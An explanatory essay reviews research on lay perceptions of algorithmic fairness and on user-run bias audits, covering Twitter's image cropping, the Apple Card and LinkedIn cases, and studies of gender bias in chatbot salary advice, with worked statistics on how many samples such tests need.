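Relevance mattered most. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgement by about 2.5, while no other property multiplied them by more than 1.3. The two properties concerned with discrimination made no significant difference. People objected to the use of school grades mainly because they couldn't see what grades had to do with bail, and whether grades stand in for race seems to have hardly influenced their judgement.

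People may still care about discrimination. None of the ten inputs was race or sex, so participants couldn't object to those. Participants also disagreed strongly about which inputs might harm protected groups, and a property that people can't agree on is unlikely to predict much. The 88% is also somewhat circular, because the same person rated both the properties and the fairness of the inputs. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. A separate group rated the properties without being asked about fairness, and the overall pattern was much the same, but this can't rule out the problem for individuals.

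Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what. This is a problem for counterfactual fairness because it relies on a causal model.

### Choosing between definitions

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, compared mathematical definitions of fairness with people's judgments. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Participants had to pick the more discriminatory algorithm and explain why.

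Asking people which of two algorithms is more discriminatory can reveal which definition of fairness they use. In a hypothetical example, three of five men and one of five women will reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags two of the men who will reoffend, the woman who will, and one woman who won't. Algorithm 2 flags all five men and the woman who will reoffend. Each makes two mistakes. Algorithm 1 flags 40% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it misses a third of the men who will reoffend and none of the women. Algorithm 2 misses nobody who will reoffend, but it flags every man and only one woman in five. Someone who judges by demographic parity would say algorithm 2 is more discriminatory, while someone who judges by equal false negative rates would say algorithm 1 is.

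A single answer is weak evidence of which definition of fairness a person follows, since people make mistakes and may have other reasons for their answers. After each answer, a program updated the probability that the person was following each of four definitions, then chose the next question that would best distinguish the remaining ones. This took about 20 questions per person, compared with at least 600 if the questions had been chosen at random.

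| Best match, with over 80% probability | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None of these | 14% | 24% |

The researchers wrongly predicted that people would care most about false positive and false negative rates in the crime scenario and about accuracy in the medical one.

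Demographic parity is also by far the easiest definition to apply by eye. A participant only has to notice that an algorithm flagged mostly Black women, whereas the other definitions require comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each group. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment in which they calculated the gaps for participants. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity. In the cancer scenario only 9 of 20 did, so ease may partly explain the original result there.

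The four definitions also left out equal false positive rates, the basis of ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS. In a further analysis, the researchers included it and left out demographic parity, and they then could not confidently match most people to any definition.

Other studies that asked people to choose between fairness rules found different preferences. Saxena and colleagues (2019) described loan decisions and compared three rules for treating individuals. A lender could treat similar applicants similarly, never favour a weaker applicant over a stronger one, or divide money in proportion to each applicant's chance of being the best choice. According to Srivastava and colleagues, people preferred the proportional rule, which is similar to calibration. Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare pairs of imperfect models for granting bail, each of which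 equalised one measure across races but left another unequal. The workers preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy overall, but for every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other side.

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms that traded accuracy against equality:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
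|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| In between | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people chose the most accurate algorithm when lives were at stake than when the algorithm predicted flu symptoms. The researchers read this as people valuing accuracy over equality when the stakes are high. But the perfectly equal algorithm is less accurate than the most accurate one for both women and men, so women also do better when people reject it for the most accurate one. The choice between the other two algorithms is harder, because switching from the most accurate one to the third raises accuracy by one point for women and lowers it by seven for men.

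### When one group starts out ahead

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. One question explained that a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate, which gave participants a reason to expect a gap between the races. Participants then rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for race A and 78% accurate for race B.

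Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew of no difference between the single-race models. When those models did differ, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the accuracy gap. Its lead over the 83% system was statistically significant, but its lead over the 88% system was less certain.

This is a strange preference, because the system that is 88% accurate for everyone detects cancer better in race B and no worse in race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original accuracies as a reference point and thought a system was fair if it kept to them. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for both races, or taken "fair" to mean something like "true to the data".

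The participants were not typical either, as Tong and colleagues recruited them through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. They kept 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, excluding those who gave up, rushed or contradicted themselves on repeated questions. Most of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale, so they would have known that more data usually improves a model. When race A had both the higher accuracy and more data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because participants suspected that race B was simply underrepresented in the data.

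The result conflicts less with the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues than it seems to. That experiment kept overall accuracy the same and varied who got which prediction, while Tong and colleagues varied accuracy and never mentioned how many people of each race got a positive result. A person could, without contradiction, want equal rates of positive predictions and tolerate unequal accuracy.

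### Small changes in the description

Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reused the loan scenario from Saxena and colleagues and got a different result. They surveyed 150 law students and young lawyers, 66 of them South African. In the scenario, two people apply for the same $50,000, and the system either splits it equally, divides it in proportion to how likely each is to repay ($31,818 and $18,181), or gives everything to one of them. Participants considered the equal split the most just and giving everything to one person the least.

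Differences between the respondents may explain some of this, but the descriptions also weren't equally informative. The description of the proportional split gave the stronger applicant's repayment rate, 70%, which implies about 40% for the other, while the description of the equal split gave no rates. Of the 73 people who commented on the equal split, 29 asked for missing details, such as the rates or the applicants' race. An equal split probably looks fairer to someone who doesn't know that one applicant is much more likely to repay.

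The same participants wrote their own definitions of algorithmic fairness. The most common theme, the absence of bias or discrimination, appeared in 51 of the 150 answers, or about a third, although Kleanthous and Kasinidou call it the majority view. Of those 51 people, 19 also mentioned using objective factors and 16 mentioned the outcome. These answers don't show agreement on one formal definition, because "no discrimination" fits demographic parity, causal discrimination and most of the definitions between them.

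### Whether people stand to gain

Participants in most of these studies judge decisions about strangers. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) made the decision seem to be about the participants themselves. They told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" status, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Workers read about the algorithm, entered their ID and were told whether they had passed. The result was random, as the researchers explained afterwards.

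Each worker also saw one of two tables of error rates. In the unbiased version, the rates were about 6% for every group. In the biased version, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with similar gaps by race and age.

Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness about 1.0 point lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Workers who saw the biased table rated it about 0.4 points lower than those who saw the unbiased one. On these figures, someone who passed under the biased algorithm would rate its fairness about 0.6 points higher than someone who failed under the unbiased one would rate that one's. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they failed.

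Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, looked for the same self-interest at the level of groups and didn't find it. In two online experiments, with 594 and 399 participants, people imagined applying to their bank for a large loan. They then saw the shares of men and women to whom the bank's algorithm had mistakenly given loans they couldn't repay. In both experiments, women and men rated an algorithm that favoured men about equally discriminatory, although Utz had expected women to object to it more.

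Women rated the *unbiased* algorithm as more discriminatory than men did. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most discriminatory, the averages were 5.00 for women and 4.49 for men in the first experiment, and 4.65 and 4.20 in the second. Women may reasonably expect lenders' algorithms to disadvantage them whatever the table shows. The most likely reason why Wang and colleagues found an effect of self-interest and Utz didn't is that Wang's workers had received a result, and having just failed is a much stronger stake than being a woman who might one day apply for a loan.

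Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, tested whether background information changes judgements. They recruited 716 Americans, about half of them white, and told everyone about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. A random half first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring, past and present. Overall, the paragraphs made no difference. They did have opposite effects on white participants and on everyone else, which cancelled out. These are the average ratings of how fair the scores were, from −3 to 3:

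| | Read nothing first | Read about discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All other participants | −1.56 | −1.17 |

The differences are small, and every group thought the algorithm unfair. The second row is surprising, though, because people from minorities became less critical of a discriminatory algorithm after reading about discrimination. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people how biased human managers have been makes an algorithm look more objective by comparison. However, only 127 of the 344 people in the "all other participants" group were Black, and the algorithm in the story discriminated specifically against Black applicants. The researchers report consistent results when they divided participants into finer racial groups.

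### Whether people understand the question

Utz's first experiment has a more basic problem. When asked afterwards whom the algorithm had favoured, only 47% of those who saw the version biased towards men answered correctly, and 29% thought it had favoured women. For the second experiment, Utz widened the gap (12.8% for men and 4.2% for women) and removed figures for age groups that might have distracted people. The share who answered correctly rose to 77%.

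Carelessness may not explain all the wrong answers. Utz notes that participants may have thought that a loan someone can't repay doesn't help the borrower, because it leads to debt.

In the second experiment, participants rated the biased algorithm 0.84 points higher for discrimination than the unbiased one. Among those who had understood the figures, the gap was 1.43 points. Only the people who had understood also thought it less acceptable for the biased algorithm to make loan decisions.

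Studies that ask people to choose between definitions of fairness are less reliable if they don't check that people can apply those definitions. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains definitions in plain language, using the familiar setting of hiring, and then scores people on a quiz. It also examines how comprehension relates to people's opinions of a definition. Other studies would benefit from a similar quiz, because a vote for equalized odds is weak evidence if the voter can't recognise a violation of it.

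### Whether the process matters apart from the result

Psychologists distinguish between fairness in who gets what and fairness in how decisions are made. Starke and colleagues drew on both ideas in their systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. According to Utz, they found that most studies ask general questions about fairness or procedure, and few measure discrimination between groups. The most consistent finding is that people rate an algorithm as less fair when they learn that it discriminates. Beyond that, Lima and colleagues, also drawing on the review, say that judgements vary significantly between individuals and contexts.

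The best evidence that process matters comes from the study of bail by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Most participants objected to half of the inputs, even though they never learned who got bail and so had no result to judge. Kleanthous and Kasinidou found something similar with an airline that used age, sex and family circumstances to choose which passengers to move off an overbooked flight. About 61% of participants thought the factors inappropriate, and 69% thought the process unfair.

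The evidence that explaining a process makes it seem fairer is weaker. In the Masters experiment, some workers read that the company published the algorithm's inputs and accuracy, and others read that it published nothing. This made no significant difference to their ratings overall. When the algorithm was biased, openness lowered its ratings by about half a point more, presumably because publishing a method doesn't excuse a bad result. Whether staff reviewed the algorithm's decisions didn't matter either. Together, all the details about how the company built and used the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

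Lima and colleagues told some participants that the hiring algorithm had learned from past human decisions and could repeat their biases. These participants believed this more strongly, but they didn't judge the algorithm differently, except that white participants trusted it somewhat less after reading the fuller explanation. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, which compared five styles of explanation. The explanations helped people understand the decisions, but their fairness ratings depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style of explanation.

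These experiments test only some kinds of explanation. A statement that a company publishes its methods is very different from a bank telling an applicant which debt led to the refusal. Utz cites more encouraging research on human decisions, which found that people are more satisfied with an unfavourable result when they know the rules in advance and are treated respectfully.

The three remedies people usually propose are an explanation, a human decision-maker and a chance to object. The chance to object has been tested least. Kleanthous and Kasinidou say that job applicants may find an algorithm fairer if they can appeal. But neither the Masters workers nor the participants in the hiring experiment could contest a decision, so those experiments can't show whether an appeal would have helped. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a successful appeal would raise fairness ratings simply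 because the person gets a better result. To separate the effect of being able to appeal from the effect of winning, a test has to look at people whose appeals fail.

People often say they would rather have a human decide. Most of the workshop participants in California trusted human judgement more, and 58% of the lawyers and law students would not trust an insurer's algorithm over a human. Harrison and colleagues found no consensus for replacing a judge with a model, even one that most participants considered fair and unbiased. The preference depends on the task, and Lima and colleagues cite research in which people thought humans fairer for work that seems to need human skills, such as hiring. It also depends on what people expect from the human. Utz describes a study in which women who feared prejudice preferred to be assessed by an algorithm.

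Most of this evidence is from Western countries, but Rasel and colleagues surveyed university students in Bangladesh. They asked about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, which are closer to what people complain about in app reviews than bail or cancer screening are. More studies of everyday products would help, because we don't know whether someone who wants demographic parity in crime prediction also wants it in a photo filter.

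### How much weight these judgements deserve

The impossibility results leave designers with a choice that mathematics can't settle. Srivastava and colleagues think that the people affected should have a say in it, and that a theory of fairness can do good only if it reflects their sense of justice. Consulting them is also practical, because a system may not last if nobody outside the company accepts its definition of fairness. Wang and colleagues mention an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency in St. Paul, Minnesota, which failed after a public outcry over possible bias against children of colour.

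The main argument against relying on these surveys is that people can be wrong about what is fair. The participants who preferred to keep a gap in cancer detection appear to have chosen worse care for one race with no benefit to the other. Few hospitals would accept that preference as a reason not to improve the system. Majorities can also be comfortable with arrangements that harm a minority, and a representative sample will include few members of that minority. Lima and colleagues add that if researchers describe an algorithm without its history, designers who follow the answers may preserve the injustice they meant to correct.

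People's fairness ratings are also unstable. If passing a test moves someone's rating more than twice as much as evidence of group bias does, a company could raise its fairness scores by approving more people, without treating groups more equally. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who evaluates algorithms through user feedback has to allow for this.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues propose that researchers use data to establish the factual properties of an input, such as whether it causes the outcome, and use surveys to learn how people reason morally from those properties to a judgment about fairness. This is appealing because their participants disagreed more about the facts than about the reasoning. But relevance, which mattered most to people, isn't a purely factual property. School grades might slightly predict missed court dates, and people would still disagree about whether that makes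 grades relevant to a decision about someone's freedom.

Lay judgements seem most useful for ruling out inputs and for choosing between lawful options that experts consider equally defensible. If 71% of people object to using school grades in bail decisions, a designer should need a very good reason to include them. But a higher error rate for a minority would not be acceptable just because most people didn't mind it, and in many cases the law on indirect discrimination would still require the company to justify it.

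## Testing whether a complaint is right

Surveys show what people think is fair, but finding out whether a particular app treats women worse than men requires testing it. The basic method is the paired test, in which the tester gives the system two inputs that differ in only one characteristic and compares the outputs. Users often try this themselves, but a badly designed test can miss real bias or suggest bias that isn't there.

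### Audits that users run

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes 15 user-led audits and divides the process into four phases. Someone notices odd behaviour, usually by accident (initiation), and tells other people about it (raising awareness). Users then propose explanations and test them (hypothesising and testing), and in the best case the company fixes the problem (remediation). Many audits skip a phase or stop early.

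An audit of the travel site Booking.com went through the phases almost in order. Guests who hated their hotel gave it the lowest mark on every question, expecting a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. They warned other travellers in the text of their reviews and tried other combinations of marks. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1. Because the guests controlled every input and the site always calculated the score the same way, a single try was enough to expose the problem, which is rarely true of tests for discrimination.

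Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They tested this by watching what happened to their reviews after a sales call. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but all of them failed, and the owners never proved the bias. Their audit still attracted far more publicity than the more successful Booking.com audit, so publicity is weak evidence that a complaint is right.

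The 15 cases can't show how often users are right either. The researchers began with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so they would rarely have found suspicions that turned out to be groundless.

Some complaints need little testing. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas, one photo was enough, because the app should never do that. Other complaints need a comparison. A professor named Sweeney searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record. The same advertisement might have appeared beside any name, so she searched for many names and found that those associated with Black people brought up more such advertisements.

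In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) studied what people contribute to such audits. They sorted 17,984 tweets about four cases by the role each tweet played. Two of the cases were the Twitter cropping and Apple Card disputes. The third was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photos. The fourth was Portrait AI, an app that redraws photos as old European paintings and often made people of colour look white.

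| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: suggests why the system behaves this way | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection: gives a test result or a personal experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: passes on news or brings people in | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation: relates the case to wider issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
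| Escalation: mostly expresses emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

A classifier assigned most of these labels and was right about 88% of the time, so the smallest percentages are unreliable. The Portrait AI figure for evidence is also too high, because many people posted their portrait just to show it off. Only about 15% of the cropping tweets, or roughly 1,700, proposed or tested an explanation. The share was about 4% in the Apple Card case, where the evidence was mainly people's reports of their own credit limits.

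In all four cases the typical participant posted one tweet. Li and colleagues think that amplification and escalation were especially important in getting companies and authorities to respond. If so, a company's response shows that a complaint drew attention, but it is little evidence that anyone had tested the complaint well.

### The faces Twitter cropped out

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted on Twitter that the video-calling program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the call. Madland's screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview of the tweet showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture to swap their positions, and the preview again showed only Madland.

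Other users began testing the preview. Three days later they posted 3,378 tweets about it in one day. In the best-known test, a user made a long picture with the white senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested the software might select for red, because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue. The user swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

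Flipping the image ruled out position as the cause, and swapping the ties ruled out the ties. But every image used the same photographs of the same two people, so some other difference between the photographs, such as the lighting, could explain every result. Repeating the test with those photographs adds little, and a test of racial bias needs many different pairs of people.

People also tend to share the results that surprise them. If 1,000 users had each tested one pair on a system with no preference, about 500 would have seen it pick the lighter-skinned person. A thread that collected only those 500 results would make the system look biased.

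Twitter had tested the software before launching it. The cropping model predicted which parts of a picture people would look at first, a property called saliency, and centred the crop on the point with the highest score. Twitter explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face had the highest-scoring point. It ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no bias. It admitted that it should have published the method when it launched the feature.

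Twitter then ran a larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). It used 621 photos of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men, all celebrities whose race and gender are recorded in the online database Wikidata. For each pair of groups, the researchers drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the cropping model, repeating this 10,000 times. Demographic parity would mean that the model cropped to each group's face half the time.

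Twitter's cropping software selected the White face in 54% of comparisons between White and Black faces (57% among women and 52% among men). The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much smaller than the threads suggested. They were wrong about gender. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) mentions reports that the software preferred men, but it selected the woman in 58% of comparisons.

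### How many pairs a test needs

Twitter's first test probably missed the racial bias because it was too small. A small test can miss the bias of a system that picks one group's face 54% of the time, because even a system with no preference would typically differ from 50% by about 0.5/√n over n pairs. This typical difference is called the standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, since chance alone would produce such a result only one time in 20.

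A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and researchers often aim for 80%. To reach that, the true share has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from 50% in total. The gap here is 0.04, so:

0.04 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n

This gives √n = 35, so the test needs about 1,200 pairs. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed. The table applies the same calculation to some of the preferences that Yee and colleagues measured.

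| Comparison | How often the first group won | Pairs needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 52% | 4,900 | about 8% |
| White people and Black people | 54% | 1,200 | about 20% |
| White women and Black women | 57% | 400 | about 50% |
| Women and men | 58% | 300 | about 60% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 110 | about 97% |

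With 200 pairs, Twitter had about a one in five chance of detecting a 54% preference, so its report of no bias could be honest and still be weak evidence that there was none. Part of the discrepancy may also come from testers using different photos, since the choice of photos affects the preference.

A single pair of faces provides almost no evidence of a preference this small, because the white face wins 54 times in 100 if the software is biased and 50 times in 100 if it isn't.

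Testing more pairs doesn't correct a biased set of photos. The 10,000 pairs give a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that margin applies only to these celebrities. The set had just 213 photos of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in any comparison that included them. A few unusual photos could have affected the result, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

The result also depends on how the tester combines the photos. Yee and colleagues also ran the model on each photo separately and compared the highest scores. The preference for women over men remained, but the preference for white over Black women shrank and, among men, the model favoured Black faces. They tentatively suggest that the model favours high contrast. Most of the photos have dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more.

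One Twitter user had earlier run 92 pairs on a plain white background, and the software favoured Black faces. That fits the contrast theory, but we can't conclude much from 92 pairs. If the true preference were 54%, a test of that size would detect it only about one time in eight.

If contrast is the explanation, the model could favor white people without anyone having trained it to. Yee and colleagues say this wouldn't excuse the result, just as a lack of intent doesn't excuse indirect discrimination.

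### Why the numbers didn't settle it

Some users also complained that the software cropped women's heads out of pictures and showed their chests. In one 2019 case, the preview of an article's picture showed two men's heads but left out the heads of both women. To test this complaint, Yee and colleagues chose 100 photos of each gender in which the model detected more than one interesting region. At most three in each 100 were cropped somewhere other than the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

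This is evidence against the idea that the model had learned to focus on women's bodies, although 100 photos can't rule out a small difference. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Someone who sees a picture of a woman's chest doesn't know that a number in the photo led the software to choose that area. Because the media have often treated women as sexual objects, the same crop can demean a woman in a way it wouldn't demean a man.

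Yee and colleagues argue that demographic parity misses representational harm more generally. The measure counts every appearance in a preview as a benefit, but the preview might accompany a story about software engineers or one about criminals. Choosing the Black man for the story about criminals could do harm, and the model has no information about the story. A model that split its choices exactly 50–50 would still make these mistakes.

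The measure also assumes that every picture has a best crop, which software can find by predicting where people look. Yee and colleagues reject this assumption and think that the person who posts a picture should decide how it appears. Their objection would stand even if the company had found no bias.

They also identified a technical problem, which they call argmax bias. The software always centred the crop on the highest-scoring point, so if one face scored even slightly higher than another, it was chosen every time, and everyone who posted that picture got the same crop. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores would spread the attention, but the same picture could then be cropped differently each time. Letting users choose the focal point would give them full control, but it would take some effort.

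Twitter stopped cropping most pictures. It began testing the change in March 2021 and extended it to everyone in May. Photos of standard proportions appeared in full, and users could see before posting how their pictures would look. Twitter concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

This was a good outcome for the users, but not all their claims were right. The racial bias was real but fairly small, the gender bias was the opposite of what they had claimed, and the software rarely focused on women's bodies. Their tests were useful mainly because they led Twitter to run a bigger one.

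### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. That November David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and he said her credit score was higher than his. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. The bank reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match the men's.

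The couples had accidentally run something close to a paired test. Spouses can be quite different as borrowers, even though they share so much that the comparison looks convincing. One may have several credit cards and a mortgage while the other has a single card. Someone who thinks of the money as belonging to both of them doesn't see these differences.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated complaints about the Apple Card. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination,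 intentional or otherwise.

The bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The reasons included credit scores, income, existing debts and missed payments, and none was unlawful. However, the regulator criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. New customers had to wait six months before they could appeal against their limit, a rule that the bank dropped after the complaints. Federal law required lenders to explain why they refused credit, but not why they set a low limit.

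Hansson and the regulator could both be sincere because they compared different things. He compared a husband and wife who shared their money, while the regulator compared men and women with similar credit records. For example, a bank could ignore sex and set a credit limit of $10,000 for anyone with a long credit history and $2,000 for anyone with a short one. A wife with a short history would then get a lower limit than a husband with a long one, even if they shared their money, while men and women with similar histories would get the same limit.

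| | Long credit history | Short credit history | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 | 20 | $8,400 |
| 100 women | 40 | 60 | $5,200 |

A regression that holds credit history constant finds no difference between men and women, yet men's average credit limit is $3,200 higher. We would expect this pattern if many couples put only the husband's name on the mortgage. The regulator's report gives no average limits for men and women, so we can't tell how large the overall gap was for the real card.

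The regulator noted in its report that even lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality, because income and credit history reflect past discrimination. It also warned couples that naming only one spouse on a mortgage makes it harder for the other to build credit.

The investigation left some room for doubt. It analysed New York applicants, but Hansson said he lived in a state where spouses own most property jointly. New York isn't one, so his household was presumably not in the data. A regression over 400,000 people could also miss a fault that affected only a few unusual couples. Li and colleagues quote a journalist, Liz O'Sullivan, who thought the regulator's method fell far short of modern auditing standards and remained convinced that the algorithm discriminated. But she offered no competing measurement, and the regulator's data are much better evidence about New York applicants than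 a few dozen stories on Twitter.

### Switching gender on LinkedIn

In November 2025, women on the professional network LinkedIn changed the gender on their profiles to male, and several reported that many more people then saw their posts. LinkedIn replied that its systems don't use gender to decide how visible a post is.

A before-and-after comparison like this is much weaker than the cropping tests, in which users could run two images a minute apart. Here, users compared different posts published on different days. The later posts may have gone out at a better hour or covered a livelier topic, and each post reached whichever followers happened to be online. At least one woman had also rewritten her profile in a more masculine style, so any rise in her views might have come from the gender setting, the new wording, or neither.

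People are most likely to test the effect of changing their listed gender on LinkedIn when their views have recently fallen. Views go up and down anyway, so after an unusually bad month the next one will probably be better, whatever the person does to their profile. Posting about the experiment can also attract readers, because people may be curious about a woman who says she has changed her listed gender to male.

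To test whether the gender on a profile affects how a platform treats its posts, a large group of women could agree in advance to report their results. Each would toss a coin every week to decide whether her profile said male or female, change nothing else, and avoid mentioning the experiment. Simpler tests are less reliable because followers who see the same text twice react differently the second time, and two people who post it at the same moment have different followers.

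If the setting has no effect, about half of the women will have higher typical views in their "male" weeks. If the true figure is 60%, the group needs about 200 women to detect the difference, by the same calculation as for the cropped faces. LinkedIn could run this experiment far more easily than its users, by showing the same post to two random sets of readers with only the author's listed gender changed.

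Even a perfect experiment of this kind would test only the gender setting, and LinkedIn's reply covers only that setting. A ranking system could still disadvantage women through a proxy, such as a writing style or industry more common among men. Detecting that would require comparing how many people see similar posts by men and women, using data that only LinkedIn has.

### Swapping names in a chatbot

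Chatbots are easier to test than social networks, since a user can start again with a different name. Above the Law's *Does AI Give Male Lawyers Better Resumes?* (2026) describes a test in which Jen Horsburgh asked Google's Gemini to tidy up her résumé, then repeated the request under a man's name. Gemini called volunteer work "community service" for Jennifer and "leadership" for Jeff. It wrote that Jennifer "assisted with" projects that Jeff "engineered".

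The contrast between Jennifer's draft and Jeff's matches a familiar stereotype, but one draft under each name isn't enough to tell whether the name caused it. Chatbots usually give different answers to the same request, so two drafts for Jennifer might have differed just as much.

A user could fix this in an afternoon by generating five drafts under each name, each in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off so that earlier drafts couldn't influence later ones. She would then remove the names, shuffle the drafts and ask a friend to pick out the five written for a man. There are 252 ways to choose five drafts from ten, so a friend who was guessing would pick the right five one time in 252. The chance is one in 20 with three drafts under each name, and one in two with one draft each, as in the original test.

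A perfect score would show that the name mattered for that résumé, but not that sex was the reason, because names also suggest age, class and race. The user would need to test several men's and women's names on several résumés before drawing a conclusion about how Gemini treats women.

Researchers have done this on a large scale for salary advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked several models what salary a job applicant should request, and ran each prompt 30 times to average out the variation. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) used 86,000 queries in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. In the first of their two studies, 6,000 requests stated the user's gender, and the model recommended $2,408 more on average when the user was a man.

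The second study sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. The applicants had the same qualifications and experience, and only first names and pronouns indicated their gender. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and amounts in between for the other two. The researchers stress the direction of the gap more than its average size because the size varies so much between models.

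The models also ranked 25 things that an applicant could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for female applicants, and company shares and relocation help higher for male applicants, although the requests included no information about children or preferences. In a separate survey, 500 American adults rated how strongly each item suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver, and the models' rankings closely followed those stereotypes.

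A single user would have trouble noticing these salary gaps, because each answer looks reasonable and users don't see the advice given to others. The gaps were modest relative to how much the recommendations varied, from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations depending on the model. If a user's own results vary about as much, the man would get the higher recommendation in roughly 54% of single comparisons for the model with the smallest gap and about 65% for the one with the largest. Detecting the smallest gap with 80% power would take about 800 requests under each kind of name, and detecting the largest would take about 50.

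Born and colleagues consider the defence that the models are only predicting what men and women tend to want. They reply that it would be discrimination to apply such predictions to someone who has expressed no preference, even if they were accurate on average. That seems right for salary in particular, since it's hard to see why a woman would want to ask for less money for the same job. It is less clear for remote work, which a woman might be glad to hear about, although a man might be too.

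The study was limited to stereotypically white names, American jobs and English prompts, and it didn't measure whether anybody followed the advice. It doesn't show whether the gap comes from the models' training data or from later adjustments. Companies update their models often, so a complaint about the current version would need a new test.

These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 2024 study of ChatGPT, in which changing the user's name produced a harmful gender stereotype in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. OpenAI's researchers used a wide range of everyday requests, whereas Born and colleagues chose one task that gave the model a lot of freedom. OpenAI's study also judged answers one pair at a time, and a judge who compared two salary recommendations $2,000 apart would probably see ordinary variation and no stereotype. The gap becomes visible only in the average of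 thousands of answers, which Born and colleagues measured.

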